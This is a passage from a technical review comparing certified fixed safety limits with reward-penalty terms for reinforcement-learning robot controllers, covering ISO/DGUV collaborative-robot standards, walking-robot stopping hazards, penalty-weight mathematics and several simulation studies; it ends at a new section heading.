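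Part 2 covers the finished application, which includes the robot, its tool, workpiece, program and surroundings. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" in both parts because only an application can be validated as collaborative. The introduction to Part 2 contrasts a robot carrying a small hot bolt with one carrying a large box of paper tissues. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes Roberta Nelson Shea, of the robot maker Universal Robots, asking whether an application is acceptable if a weak, force-limited robot is handling a knife. A torque limit suitable for a robot carrying the tissues would not make a robot handling a knife safe.

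Most of the requirements for such applications come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. It divides the body into 29 regions and sets its contact limits at the onset of pain. The limits draw on experiments with 100 volunteers at the University of Mainz, although slides from Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, note that some values came from the literature and had not been verified. The specification sets separate limits for clamping, when a body part is trapped, and for brief impacts, where people can tolerate more. DGUV (2019) explains that the force limits are for blunt surfaces and the pressure limits for semi-sharp ones, since the same force hurts more on a smaller area.

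A simple calculation links the permitted force to a speed. If a coasting arm hits a hand that cannot move away, all of the arm's kinetic energy goes into compressing the hand, which acts roughly like a spring:

½ × mass × speed² = force² ÷ (2 × stiffness)

speed = force ÷ √(mass × stiffness)

Changing a robot's workpiece or padding changes its safe speed. DGUV's measuring method represents a hand with a spring of 75 N per millimetre. With a moving mass of 10 kg and a force limit of 140 N, the highest speed is 0.16 m/s. Adding a 5 kg workpiece lowers this to 0.13 m/s. Without the workpiece, padding that makes the contact a third as stiff raises the speed to 0.28 m/s. These figures aren't usable settings, because the calculation ignores the motor's own push and the higher force allowed in a brief impact.

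In practice, DGUV asks the company that builds the application to work through the following steps:

1. List the foreseeable contacts, such as a worker reaching in to catch a falling part or leaning over to watch.
2. Measure the force and pressure of the relevant ones with a fixed device that imitates the body part.
3. If a value is too high, lower the robot's force and speed limits.
4. If the pressure is still too high, change the design, for example with larger contact surfaces or a more elastic gripper.

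ISO has moved most of this material into ISO 10218-2, where the contact limits are in an informative annex, which makes them guidance rather than requirements. The older specification remains in force, but ISO (2016) now lists it as due for revision. Its planned successor, ISO 15066-1, will cover biomechanical thresholds and data, so the permitted forces may change. Work on it began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project record from DIN, the German standards body.

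### Certifying a limit without analysing the network

IEC 61800-5-2 does not cover whether the commands sent to a drive are valid. A tester can therefore check a speed limit without knowing whether the commands come from a neural network, a handwritten program or a damaged cable. The tester makes the motor exceed the limit and measures how quickly the drive reacts. The rest of the work concerns faults in the safety function itself, which IEC lists for parts such as cables, connectors and position sensors.

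DGUV expects safety functions on collaborative arms to meet category 3 and performance level d of ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related machine controls. Category 3 means that no single fault may disable the function. Designers usually achieve this with two channels that check each other. Performance level d means that the function has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Engineers can estimate a function's dangerous failure rate from the failure rates of a limited number of parts.

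A reward penalty leaves no such function to examine, because a trained policy contains no threshold that an engineer could test and no reaction that they could time. An engineer could still run the policy and count violations. Showing with 95% confidence that it produces fewer than one dangerous event per million hours would require about three million hours of operation without one. That is more than 340 years for a single robot, or about four months for a thousand robots, under conditions that match actual use. The count would have to start again after any retraining, because retraining produces a new network.

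DGUV's measuring rules are stricter still. When testers measure contact forces, they may not rely on any force or speed limit that is not a designated safety function. They must switch such limits off or assume the maximum possible force, speed and range. Training a policy to move gently therefore doesn't improve the assessment, because testers must assume that the policy could command the robot's full speed. The same rule applies to ordinary software clipping. Software-based limits can count, since ISO 10218-1 has a clause on them, but only if they meet the reliability requirements for safety functions.

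A learning robot's hardware can already be certified. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that the testing company SGS Fimko had certified its MR-1 arm, which can move at up to 10 m/s, to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. Mantis says all of the arm's safety functions meet performance level d. The certificates cover the arm and its controls, and anyone who installs it still has to assess the application under ISO 10218-2.

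After that assessment, DGUV calls for yearly inspections and lists a change of program among the events that may alter the contact forces. Retraining a policy would presumably count as a program change, although it should matter less if the original measurements were based on the worst motion the limits allow.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

An arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely because the base keeps it upright and brakes can hold its joints against gravity after the torque goes off. The main exception is clamping, where an arm that stops while pressing a hand against a table keeps the hand trapped. DGUV therefore requires a way for people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

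A walking robot stays upright only while its motors correct its balance. Safe torque off makes its legs go limp, and safe stop 1 does the same after braking the joints. Safe stop 2 keeps the joints powered but rigid, which keeps the robot upright only if it is standing squarely on both feet. Even a speed limit can cause a fall if it triggers just as the robot swings a leg quickly to recover from a stumble. A tight limit that stops the robot may therefore be more dangerous than a loose one, whereas a limit that only reduces the command leaves the legs working.

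A limit on walking speed does not reduce the energy or impact speed of a fall. An 80 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.85 metres above the ground releases about 670 joules when it falls flat, compared with the 10 joules of kinetic energy it has when walking at 0.5 m/s. If a robot 1.7 metres tall tips over like a rigid pole, its head reaches the ground at about 7 m/s.

Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), although their makers know of no serious injuries caused by one. Manufacturers address the risk in different ways. Agility's robots work inside a plexiglass cage at a car-parts factory. Dexmate mounts the arms on a heavy wheeled base instead of legs. Neura Robotics' founder says its 80 kg robot, 4NE1, is designed to try to regain its balance after a fault and to collapse onto itself if it can't.

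A controlled collapse weakens the argument for certifying limits separately. Cutting the torque requires almost no knowledge of what the robot is doing, but folding its legs safely requires power, working sensors and a controller that can handle many postures. That controller then becomes part of the safety function. If it is a neural network, the assessor has to do the kind of analysis that an independent limit was supposed to make unnecessary. A simpler, hand-written controller would be easier to assess, but it would have to work from any posture in which the main policy might fail.

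Existing safety standards do not fully cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not apply in industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover these robots, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It excludes robots for homes and other non-industrial settings, and robots that a person steers continuously.

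ISO listed the document as a committee draft in June 2026, with consultation under way and the enquiry, approval and publication stages still to come. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade group A3, gave May 2028 as the target for publication. Until it is published, makers of industrial walking robots have no dedicated ISO safety standard for certifying how their machines stop. A second part, on integrating these robots into applications, will follow separately.

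Other standards for walking robots have progressed faster. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reports on a new international standard for testing them on stairs, slopes and obstacles, but the standard rates performance rather than safety. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, which limits the force of a collision while walking but not the force of a fall.

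## Penalty terms in the reward

A penalty term reduces the reward for dangerous commands but, unlike a fixed limit, still allows the policy to issue them. Whether the penalty's weight is large enough to discourage those commands depends on the rest of the reward.

### A typical walking reward

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) trained policies for seven simulated walking robots. They reused rewards designed for PPO, the most common training algorithm for legged robots. The table lists the main reward terms and their weights for the Go1 and the Unitree H1, a humanoid.

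| Term | Quantity computed at each step | Weight, Go1 | Weight, H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | exp(−error² ÷ 0.25), which is 1 at exactly the commanded speed | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Torque | Sum of squared joint torques | −0.0002 | none |
| Acceleration | Sum of squared joint accelerations | −0.00000025 | −0.000000125 |
| Action rate | Sum of squared changes in the policy's outputs since the last step | −0.01 | −0.005 |
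| Joint limit | Total distance of joints past their soft limits | none | −1.0 |
| Termination | 1 if the robot fails, otherwise 0 | none | −200 |

The torque and acceleration terms protect the motor windings and gears, as limits on the same quantities do. The action-rate term discourages sudden jumps in the target angle. The joint-limit term starts at a soft limit somewhat short of the end stop, so it penalizes the robot before the joint hits the stop.

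Other designers add terms for particular kinds of damage. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) penalizes changes in the force on each foot, to prevent large motor backlash. It also penalizes the absolute value of the joints' mechanical work. Without the absolute value, the policy could increase its reward through negative work by exploiting errors in the simulated contact with the ground.

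The weights determine how these terms trade off against each other. On the Go1, raising one joint's torque from 10 to 20 Nm reduces the reward by 0.0002 × (400 − 100) = 0.06 per step. Walking 0.1 m/s slower than commanded also reduces it by about 0.06. Using the extra torque therefore increases the total reward whenever it corrects a speed error larger than about 0.1 m/s, whether or not the gearbox can withstand the load.

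The torque term does not account for the torque at which a gear breaks. The penalty is 0.24 per step when twelve joints each apply 10 Nm, and also when a single joint applies 35 Nm while the others rest. If the gearboxes can carry 25 Nm, only the second motion could destroy one.

### Linear and quadratic penalties

Suppose a robot earns 1 point of reward for each unit of speed above a limit, and x is the excess. A linear penalty of weight w and a quadratic one give these totals:

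linear: x − w × x

quadratic: x − w × x²

With the linear penalty, a small change in the weight w can switch the best policy from the largest possible violation to none. Each unit of speed above the limit adds 1 − w to the reward. At w = 0.9 this is a gain of 0.1, so the best policy goes as fast as the hardware allows. At w = 1.1 the reward falls by 0.1 per unit, so the best policy stays at the limit.

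With a squared penalty of weight w, the total is highest at an excess of x = 1 ÷ (2w), which is 0.5 at w = 1 and 0.05 at w = 10. No finite weight brings the excess to zero, because a very small excess adds almost no penalty but still increases the reward at the full rate.

Both results depend on the reward for speed. If an engineer doubles that reward to make the robot move faster, the linear penalty with w = 1.1 stops working and the quadratic one leaves twice the excess, even though neither penalty term has changed.

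For some problems, no penalty weight gives the right answer. A robot might be able to stand, walk or run. Standing earns 0 points with no impact on the gears, walking earns 1 with an impact of 1, and running earns 3 with an impact of 2. If the gears can take an impact of 1, walking is the best permitted choice. But a linear penalty on impact with weight w gives scores of 0, 1 − w and 3 − 2w. Running wins when w is below 1.5 and standing wins when it is above, so no weight makes walking win. *Position* (2025), which argues against fixed penalties in deep learning, proves that the same failure occurs in a simple concave problem and adds that checking for it in advance would require solving the constrained problem first.

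A penalty that counts only the impact above the limit would fix this case, since any weight above 2 makes walking the best choice. The H1's joint-limit term works this way. The torque and acceleration terms have no threshold, so they also penalize harmless motion.

Random variation in the actions makes an exact limit harder to hold. A policy whose average speed sits at the limit exceeds it on about half of all steps. A heavier linear penalty lowers the average but doesn't eliminate the violations. If reward rises at the same rate below the limit as above it, and the random variation has a fixed size, the best policy under a penalty of weight w exceeds the limit on a share 1 ÷ w of the steps. At that share, the reward gained from a slightly higher average equals the added penalty, which applies only on steps above the limit. With w = 10, the robot still exceeds the limit on a tenth of its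 steps. But its average is below the limit, so the violations in this example stop if the engineer turns the variation off after training.

Traue, Book and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control*, saw a similar pattern in ten policies that controlled a simulated motor. Each training attempt (episode) ended if the motor exceeded a safety limit. Violations were as frequent at the end of training as at the start. They think one likely reason is that the policy pushed quantities such as the current to the highest allowed value, where a little noise was enough to exceed it.

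### How large a penalty must be

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate a penalty large enough to make the optimal policy safe. They call a state irrecoverable if harm has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided, as when a joint is moving too fast to brake before its end stop. An action is unsafe if it leads directly to harm or to an irrecoverable state.

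Their calculation treats harm as permanent. Once the robot enters a harmful state it stays there and receives −C at every step forever. Suppose that harm follows within H steps of an unsafe action, that ordinary rewards lie between rmin and rmax, and that γ is the discount factor. The most the robot can gain from the unsafe action is the maximum reward for H steps, followed by the penalty:

[rmax × (1 − γ^H) − C × γ^H] ÷ (1 − γ)

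After a safe action, the robot can avoid harm forever. Even if it earns the minimum reward at every step, it gets

rmin ÷ (1 − γ)

The safe action is always better if the second amount exceeds the first, which gives

C > (rmax − rmin) ÷ γ^H − rmax

The derivation holds if the unsafe action is the first of the H steps. Thomas and colleagues start their horizon at the state after the action, so strictly their exponent should be H + 1. At γ = 0.99, this correction raises the first term by only 1%.

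With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and 50 decisions a second, the formula gives these values:

| Steps until harm | Time until harm | C must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 seconds | 0.11 |
| 100 | 2 seconds | 1.73 |
| 500 | 10 seconds | 151 |

The penalty C needed for quick harm is small because it only has to cancel the reward the robot can collect before the harm occurs. The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay between the action and the harm. For damage that appears after an hour, C would need 786 digits, far more than the number formats used in training can hold. Slow wear therefore has to be penalized indirectly, for example through a penalty on torque reversals.

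The result assumes that the engineer can list the harmful states, that the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and that harm follows within a known time. Most importantly, it assumes that training finds the optimal policy. With the penalty from the first row, the worst safe choice beats the best unsafe one by about 0.4 points, when the total reward can reach 100. A neural network's estimate of future reward can easily be wrong by more than that.

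Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated robots. Their program learned a model of each robot, used it to look ten steps ahead, and set the penalty C by the formula from the rewards seen so far. It earned at least as much reward as several other safe-learning methods, with a fraction of their violations. It still had some violations, as does any program that must learn the model and the policy from experience. When the researchers set C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations and slower learning.

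### Random outcomes and the Minmax penalty

The penalty C is harder to calculate when outcomes are random, because even a careful action carries some risk, and raising C makes that action look worse too. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension that separates actions with a risk of harm below p from riskier ones, which cause harm within H steps with probability at least q. The formula works only if q × γ^H is greater than p, but q can't exceed p under their definitions, so the sketch does not give a usable penalty.

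Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, take a different route. They study tasks that end when the robot reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, without discounting, and call a policy safe if it makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. Their Minmax penalty is

(rmax − rmin) × D ÷ K

The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability, K, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 when outcomes are fully predictable and 0 when actions make no difference. The reward for an unsafe ending must be below the negative of the amount calculated from D and K, or below rmin if that is lower.

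To see why D matters, suppose each move loses 1 point, the goal is two moves away and an unsafe state is one move away. With no extra penalty, the best policy enters the unsafe state, because that loses 1 point and reaching the goal loses 2. The formula gives a penalty of 1 × 2 ÷ 1 = 2, and any larger penalty makes the goal the better choice. If the moves become so random that K falls to 0.2, dividing by K multiplies the required penalty by five.

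The formula is best read as giving a penalty that is large enough whatever the task rewards are. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, which is too strong. If reaching the goal in the same example earned 100 points, the formula would give a penalty of 202, but the robot would head for the goal with no added penalty.

A penalty far above that amount is safe in theory but slows training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5 in a grid world with a lava square, where a quarter of the moves were random. Small penalties produced policies that ended in the lava, and large ones made training take longer. Because D and K are hard to measure, their practical method estimates the penalty during training as the gap between the highest and lowest future rewards that the network predicts. In a simulated navigation task, the robot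 failed far less often with this method than with an ordinary method or two constrained ones. It also earned less reward, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe the policies as very risk-averse. The method covers only harm that ends the task, and it assigns the same penalty to all such harm, whether a broken vase or an injured child.

### Standing still and falling on purpose

A robot can avoid most motion penalties by hardly moving. The speed-tracking term does little to prevent this because it is almost flat far from the commanded speed. A Go1 that stands still when told to walk at 1 m/s gains only 0.03 points per step by speeding up to 0.1 m/s. It loses twice as many points if it raises one joint's torque from 10 to 20 Nm to get moving. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), which trains robots to cross obstacles, adds a bonus whenever the forward speed is within a band around the commanded speed.

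*SHOES* (2026) adapts a trained walking policy to changed hardware. When the extra reward terms that had shaped the original gait kept non-zero weights during adaptation, the policy collapsed into standing still or walking conservatively. *SHOES* therefore sets all of these terms to zero, since the frozen original network already contains their effects.

Discounting can also encourage delay. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), the robot receives its main reward for being at a target when the episode ends, and receives penalties during the episode, which are larger while it walks. The policy therefore increases its discounted return by putting off the walk, because at γ = 0.99 a penalty postponed by 100 steps counts for only 37% as much. The designers added a penalty for stalling.

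If penalties outweigh rewards for long enough, the robot may score highest by ending the episode. Suppose a struggling robot loses 0.5 points per step and the discount factor is 0.99. If it carries on indefinitely, it loses 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 50 discounted points. If a fall ends the episode with a penalty of 10 points, the policy scores 40 points more by falling.

Traue and colleagues warn of this for motor control, where a policy that receives only negative rewards could learn to exceed a limit to stop the losses. For rewards between −1 and 0, they propose a final penalty of 1 ÷ (1 − γ), or 100 points at γ = 0.99. This equals the discounted total of the worst possible reward at every future step, so ending early never gives a better return. The formula of Thomas and colleagues gives the same total when harm is immediate. The H1's termination penalty of 200 works similarly. At PPO's discount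 factor of 0.99, it makes falling worse than carrying on unless the expected loss from carrying on exceeds 2 points per step.

Designers can also use the reward to encourage a robot to stay upright. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* gives the robot 1 point for every time step it survives, to prioritize survival over following commands in difficult situations. In *Learning Time-optimized Path Tracking with or without Sensory Feedback* (2022), a fall by the humanoid ARMAR-4 ends the episode and lowers its total reward, so the network learns to stay upright. But a robot also receives a survival bonus for standing still, which encourages excessive caution.

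Another solution is to raise every negative reward to zero, as *SafeExplorer* (2026) does for the Go1. A fall then earns zero and no later step can earn less, so falling never improves the score. However, this also removes the difference between penalties that exceed the task reward. With a task reward of 1, penalties of 1.5 and 5 both produce a total of zero, so the gentler motion earns no more immediate reward.

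### Weights without physical units

An engineer can take a torque limit in newton-metres from a motor's data sheet, but has to find a torque penalty weight, such as −0.0002, by repeatedly training a policy, measuring its torques and adjusting the weight. Sabatini and colleagues' torque weight for the Go1 is twenty times the one for ANYmal, another four-legged robot, and an inspector cannot determine from these penalty weights the highest torque that either robot will use.

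*Walk These Ways* (2022) calls tuning penalty weights tedious because it takes repeated rounds of training and deployment, and notes that engineers must repeat it for new tasks. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) cites a reward with 16 terms and 11 different weights, and adds that adjusting a single setting may take four more training runs. Engineers must tune penalty weights for each task, just as critics say they must tune fixed limits, and they have less to guide them when choosing the weights.

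The training program can set the penalty weights automatically. A common approach raises a penalty's weight while the robot breaks a constraint and lowers it afterwards. The weight may start near zero and need many updates to become effective, and the robot keeps breaking the constraint in the meantime.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong avoid this delay with a rule called ROGER, which recalculates the weights from how close the robot is to thresholds in physical units. For a walking robot that should not tilt more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction, it works as follows:

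1. It estimates the sideways tilt (roll) and the forward tilt (pitch) at each moment of an episode from recent episodes, with an allowance of three standard deviations for random exploration.
2. It divides each estimate by its threshold and squares the result.
3. It adds the squares, caps the sum at 1 and gives that share of the total weight to the penalties.
4. It divides this share among the penalties in proportion to their squares and leaves the rest to the reward for speed.

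If the estimated roll is 0.10 radians and the pitch is 0.06, dividing each by 0.2 and squaring gives a weight of 0.25 for roll and 0.09 for pitch, which leaves 0.66 for speed. If the roll reaches 0.2 radians, the weight on speed drops to zero and the policy learns only to tilt less.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong compared ROGER with other methods on a simulated Unitree B1, a 60 kg four-legged robot, after searching for good settings for each. ROGER's policies reached 0.6 m/s. A well-tuned fixed penalty reached about 0.3 m/s, as did CRPO, a method that trains on the penalties alone whenever a violation exceeds a tolerance. They report a 50% advantage for ROGER, although these rounded speeds suggest it was about twice as fast. All three methods rarely exceeded the tilt threshold during training, with one violation in 50,000 steps for ROGER, three in 25,000 for the fixed penalty and none in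 25,000 for CRPO. ROGER's violation came from exploration and did not recur when the robot repeated the motion without exploration. Training on speed alone also produced 0.6 m/s, but the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees. A carefully tuned fixed weight could already keep the robot level, so ROGER's advantage seems to be that it did this without reducing speed.

A real B1 then learned to walk from scratch in about an hour, without falling in any of five trials. It reached 0.3 m/s after 250 episodes, while dragging a 15 kg safety frame attached by slack ropes. Learning was gentler than usual because the policy was a small network built around a rhythm generator, controlled only eight joints, and explored by varying its parameters once per episode instead of adding noise at every step.

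ROGER is based on the assumptions that the best motion needs almost no penalized behavior and that small changes in the policy cause small changes in the motion. A simulated one-legged hopper violates both assumptions because it needs torque to hop and falls easily. The hopper still traveled 20% farther and used 57% less torque on average with ROGER than with the standard reward, but ROGER could not guarantee that it would stay upright. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong also found that ROGER could fail on the four-legged robot if the learning rate was too high.

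Thresholds in radians or newton-metres are much easier to choose than penalty weights, but someone still has to choose them, as with a fixed limit. Like any penalty, one with a threshold affects the robot's behaviour only through training.

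## Fixed limits and penalties compared in experiments

A penalty is most likely to keep a robot within its limits when the robot gains little by approaching them. Kiemel and Kröger tested the opposite case, a task in which the best possible motion keeps the robot at its limits almost all the time.

### A simulated arm rewarded for speed

In *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, Kiemel and Kröger rewarded a simulated seven-joint KUKA arm for moving all its joints as fast as possible for five seconds. The best strategy is to swing each joint back and forth between its position limits. They trained some networks with their moving range of accelerations, which always leaves each joint room to brake, and others with one of two penalties. The gradual penalty lowered the reward whenever a joint's position or velocity was above 50% of its maximum. The all-or-nothing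 penalty set the reward to zero whenever a position or velocity exceeded its limit.

They trained each network until it stopped improving and then generated 1,000 motions with it, once at 240 decisions a second and once at 20. In the results below, speeds and positions are given as fractions of their limits, and the violation rate is the share of motions that broke a limit at least once.

| Decisions per second | Method | Average speed | Violation rate | Highest position | Highest speed |
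|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Moving range | 0.91 | 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 240 | Gradual penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 240 | All-or-nothing penalty | 0.71 | 52.7% | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 20 | Moving range | 0.88 | 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | Gradual penalty | 0.44 | 1.2% | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| 20 | All-or-nothing penalty | 0.58 | 41.5% | 1.14 | 1.69 |

The highest average speed that the limits allow is 0.92 at both decision rates, so the moving range slowed the arm very little. The gradual penalty cut its speed by about half. At 20 decisions a second, the trained policy averaged 0.44, while random actions within the moving range averaged 0.43.

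The gradual penalty still did not prevent violations. At 240 decisions a second, 80 of the 1,000 motions broke a limit, which is more than one every 65 seconds of movement. The arm stayed below its speed limit but overshot a position limit by up to 25%. At 20 decisions a second, it stayed within its position limits but exceeded a speed limit by up to 14%. Testing the penalty at one decision rate would therefore have revealed little about which limit the arm would break at the other.

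With the all-or-nothing penalty, joints moved at up to 1.69 times the speed limit, where they have almost three times the kinetic energy they would have at the limit. One likely reason is that this penalty has no effect until a joint exceeds the limit. As Kiemel and Kröger describe it, the policy then loses only the reward for the current step, so a brief overshoot at the end of a fast swing reduces the total reward only slightly.

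This comparison favours fixed limits in two ways. First, Kiemel and Kröger chose a task that requires motion near the limits, and they acknowledge that penalties encourage the arm to stay away from the limits. Second, the gradual penalty began at half the limit, so it penalized the fast motion that the task rewarded. The best policy averages 92% of the speed limit. They report only one version of each penalty, and a gradual penalty that started at 90% of the limit might have allowed much faster motion. They did not test penalties on their second task, in which the arm balanced a ball on a plate. The results show that two simple penalties failed on a demanding task in simulation.

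When the task does not reward extreme motion, well-designed penalties can keep a robot within its limits more often than a method that treats the limits as constraints. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) compares methods for keeping a humanoid's commands smooth as it follows a commanded walking speed. One method penalizes both the change in the policy's outputs and the change in that change. With these penalties, at least one upper-body joint exceeded the limit on output changes in 0.18% of time steps, and at least one lower-body joint did in 0.31%. With Constraints as Terminations, which builds the limits into the training algorithm, the upper-body figure was 1.43%.

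The humanoid's percentages, which look much smaller than the arm's, count time steps instead of whole motions. At 240 decisions a second, a five-second motion has 1,200 steps, so 1,000 motions have 1.2 million. The arm's violation rate of 8.0% means 80 of every 1,000 motions had a violation, which could come from as few as 80 steps, or 0.007% of the total. On a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, a rate of 0.31% of steps would mean a violation about every six and a half seconds on average.

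### A learned safety layer and reward shaping

An earlier comparison also favoured correcting actions over penalizing them. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added a safety layer after the policy, which changes an unsafe action as little as possible. Kiemel and Kröger calculate their limits from known equations of motion, but this layer uses a small neural network that learns how actions affect a measured quantity, such as the distance to a wall. The network's output, g, is the sensitivity of that quantity to the action:

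next value ≈ current value + g × action

If the predicted value exceeds the limit, the layer subtracts just enough from the action:

safe action = action − g × (predicted value − limit) ÷ g²

Suppose a ball is at 0.85 on a track, the limit is 0.90 and g is 0.1. An action of 1.0 would take the ball to 0.95, which is 0.05 too far. The layer subtracts 0.1 × 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 0.5, and the remaining action of 0.5 takes the ball to 0.90. With several motors, g and the action are lists of numbers, but the calculation still takes only a few lines of code. It assumes the action would break at most one limit at a time.

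Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball followed a moving target along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, a spaceship flew to a target through a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a boundary ended the episode. They compared the layer with reward shaping, which penalized the agent for entering a strip along each boundary. They tried six strip widths, from 0.08 to 0.23, and ran each version with ten random seeds.

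No run with the safety layer broke a limit on any task. With reward shaping, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every width, and the best width varied between tasks without a clear pattern. The spaceship learned to reach its target only with the safety layer, and it scored worse with the penalty than with no penalty.

Some features of the experiment favored the layer. Dalal and colleagues varied the width of the penalized strip but kept the penalty on each task fixed at about the size of the task's own reward. Episodes also ended at the first violation, which cut short the unprotected spaceship's attempts and gave it fewer chances to reach the target and learn from the reward there. Some of the layer's advantage in learning therefore comes from this rule.

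The layer predicts only one step ahead, so it cannot stop a fast-moving body at the last moment. Dalal and colleagues therefore started the corrections early, 0.1 from the ball's boundary and 0.05 from the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide. They trained the layer beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Some of these episodes could end in violations, and the count of zero violations excludes them. They suggest that on real equipment the data could come from existing logs, and a cautious backup controller could take over before a violation caused harm.

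When Dalal and colleagues collected that data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, instead of drawing a new action at every step, the network predicted the safety values more accurately, but the layer was less effective at preventing violations. A low prediction error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a learned limit will work.

The method has also failed on a harder task, controlling a simulated drone with twelve state variables. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) report in *Safety Filtering While Training* that it did not converge. They suspect that the number of variables and the difficulty of keeping the drone safe were to blame.

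### How projection hides information from the learner

A safety layer of this kind is a form of projection, and projection removes information that the training algorithm could use. For example, if two motors share a power supply and their combined current may not exceed 1 unit, projection reduces a policy output of 0.8 for each motor to 0.5 each, and does the same to an output of 1.2 for each. As with clipping, both outputs earn the same reward, so the training algorithm cannot learn that the first was closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

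When the limit changes an output of 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3, the algorithm loses information only about how far the output lies beyond the limit. It can still learn how to divide the current between the motors. Where several limits meet, as when each motor also has its own maximum, the algorithm can lose information about every direction at once.

The effect on learning depends on where the projection takes place. Many algorithms train two networks, the policy and a critic, which estimates the future reward that an action will bring. The algorithm then adjusts the policy in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises. Markgraf and colleagues compare two arrangements:

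- In the environment, the projection is part of the world in which the robot acts. The critic learns from the policy's raw outputs, and a perfect critic would give the same estimate for 0.8 and 1.2. Its estimates are then flat in the direction of the safe set, so they cannot guide the policy back.
- In the policy, the projection is the last layer of the network, and the critic sees only safe actions. The algorithm has to calculate how a change in the raw output would change the safe action. If both outputs rise from 0.8 to 0.9, the safe action stays at 0.5 and 0.5, so the calculated effect is zero and the policy does not change in that direction.

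Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both arrangements. Training is also identical for algorithms such as A2C, in which the policy samples its actions from a distribution and the critic scores only the robot's state. Training differs between the arrangements for TD3, the other algorithm they tested, whose policy always gives the same output in the same state.

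With TD3, placing the projection in the environment has an accidental advantage over placing it in the policy. Small errors in the critic can leave a slope where its estimates should be flat, so the policy can still receive a gradient. When the projection is in the policy, the zero gradient comes from the projection's geometry and persists however well or badly the critic learns.

### Penalizing the correction

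The usual remedy is to combine the fixed limit with a penalty on the size of its correction:

penalty = w × (distance between the raw output and the safe action)²

With a weight w of 1, the penalty is 0.18 points for an output of 0.8 for each of the two motors and 0.98 points for an output of 1.2. The algorithm can now distinguish the two outputs, and the robot still executes only safe actions.

When the limit is built into the policy, a penalty in the reward does not solve the problem, because the calculated effect of changing the raw output is still zero. One solution is to add the squared distance between the raw output and the safe set to the policy network's training loss, but this moves the output only to the edge of the set. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to estimate future corrections from the raw outputs, which can move the output into the interior.

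The experiments applied these methods to a pendulum, a simple flying robot, a point navigating around obstacles, and a building's heating and battery. The table shows the average scores with TD3, where values closer to zero are better. The columns with a remedy use the best of four weights, from 0.1 to 2.0.

| Task | In the environment | In the environment, with penalty | In the policy | In the policy, with the better remedy |
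|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Flying robot | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Putting the projection in the policy without a remedy was clearly worse than the other arrangement on three of the four tasks, because several training runs failed to converge. With a remedy, it matched or beat the other arrangement on all four tasks. It also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Scores varied widely between runs, and choosing the best weight after the test makes the methods with a remedy look somewhat better than they would in normal use.

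The penalty's weight had to be tuned as carefully as the weights of ordinary motion penalties. In the navigation task, an obstacle always lay between the start and the goal, so the shortest safe route ran along the edge of the safe set. With the projection in the environment, raising the weight from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered the average score from −32.7 to −48.1. It also raised the average number of corrections from 80 to 97, although the penalty was meant to reduce them. On the pendulum with A2C, a weight of 0.5 improved the score from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2.0 improved it only to −156.

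Kiemel and Kröger's moving range largely avoids action aliasing because it rescales outputs instead of projecting them. Their braking check for collisions and torque still causes it, because all rejected outputs lead to the same braking motion.

### Thirteen algorithms under action constraints

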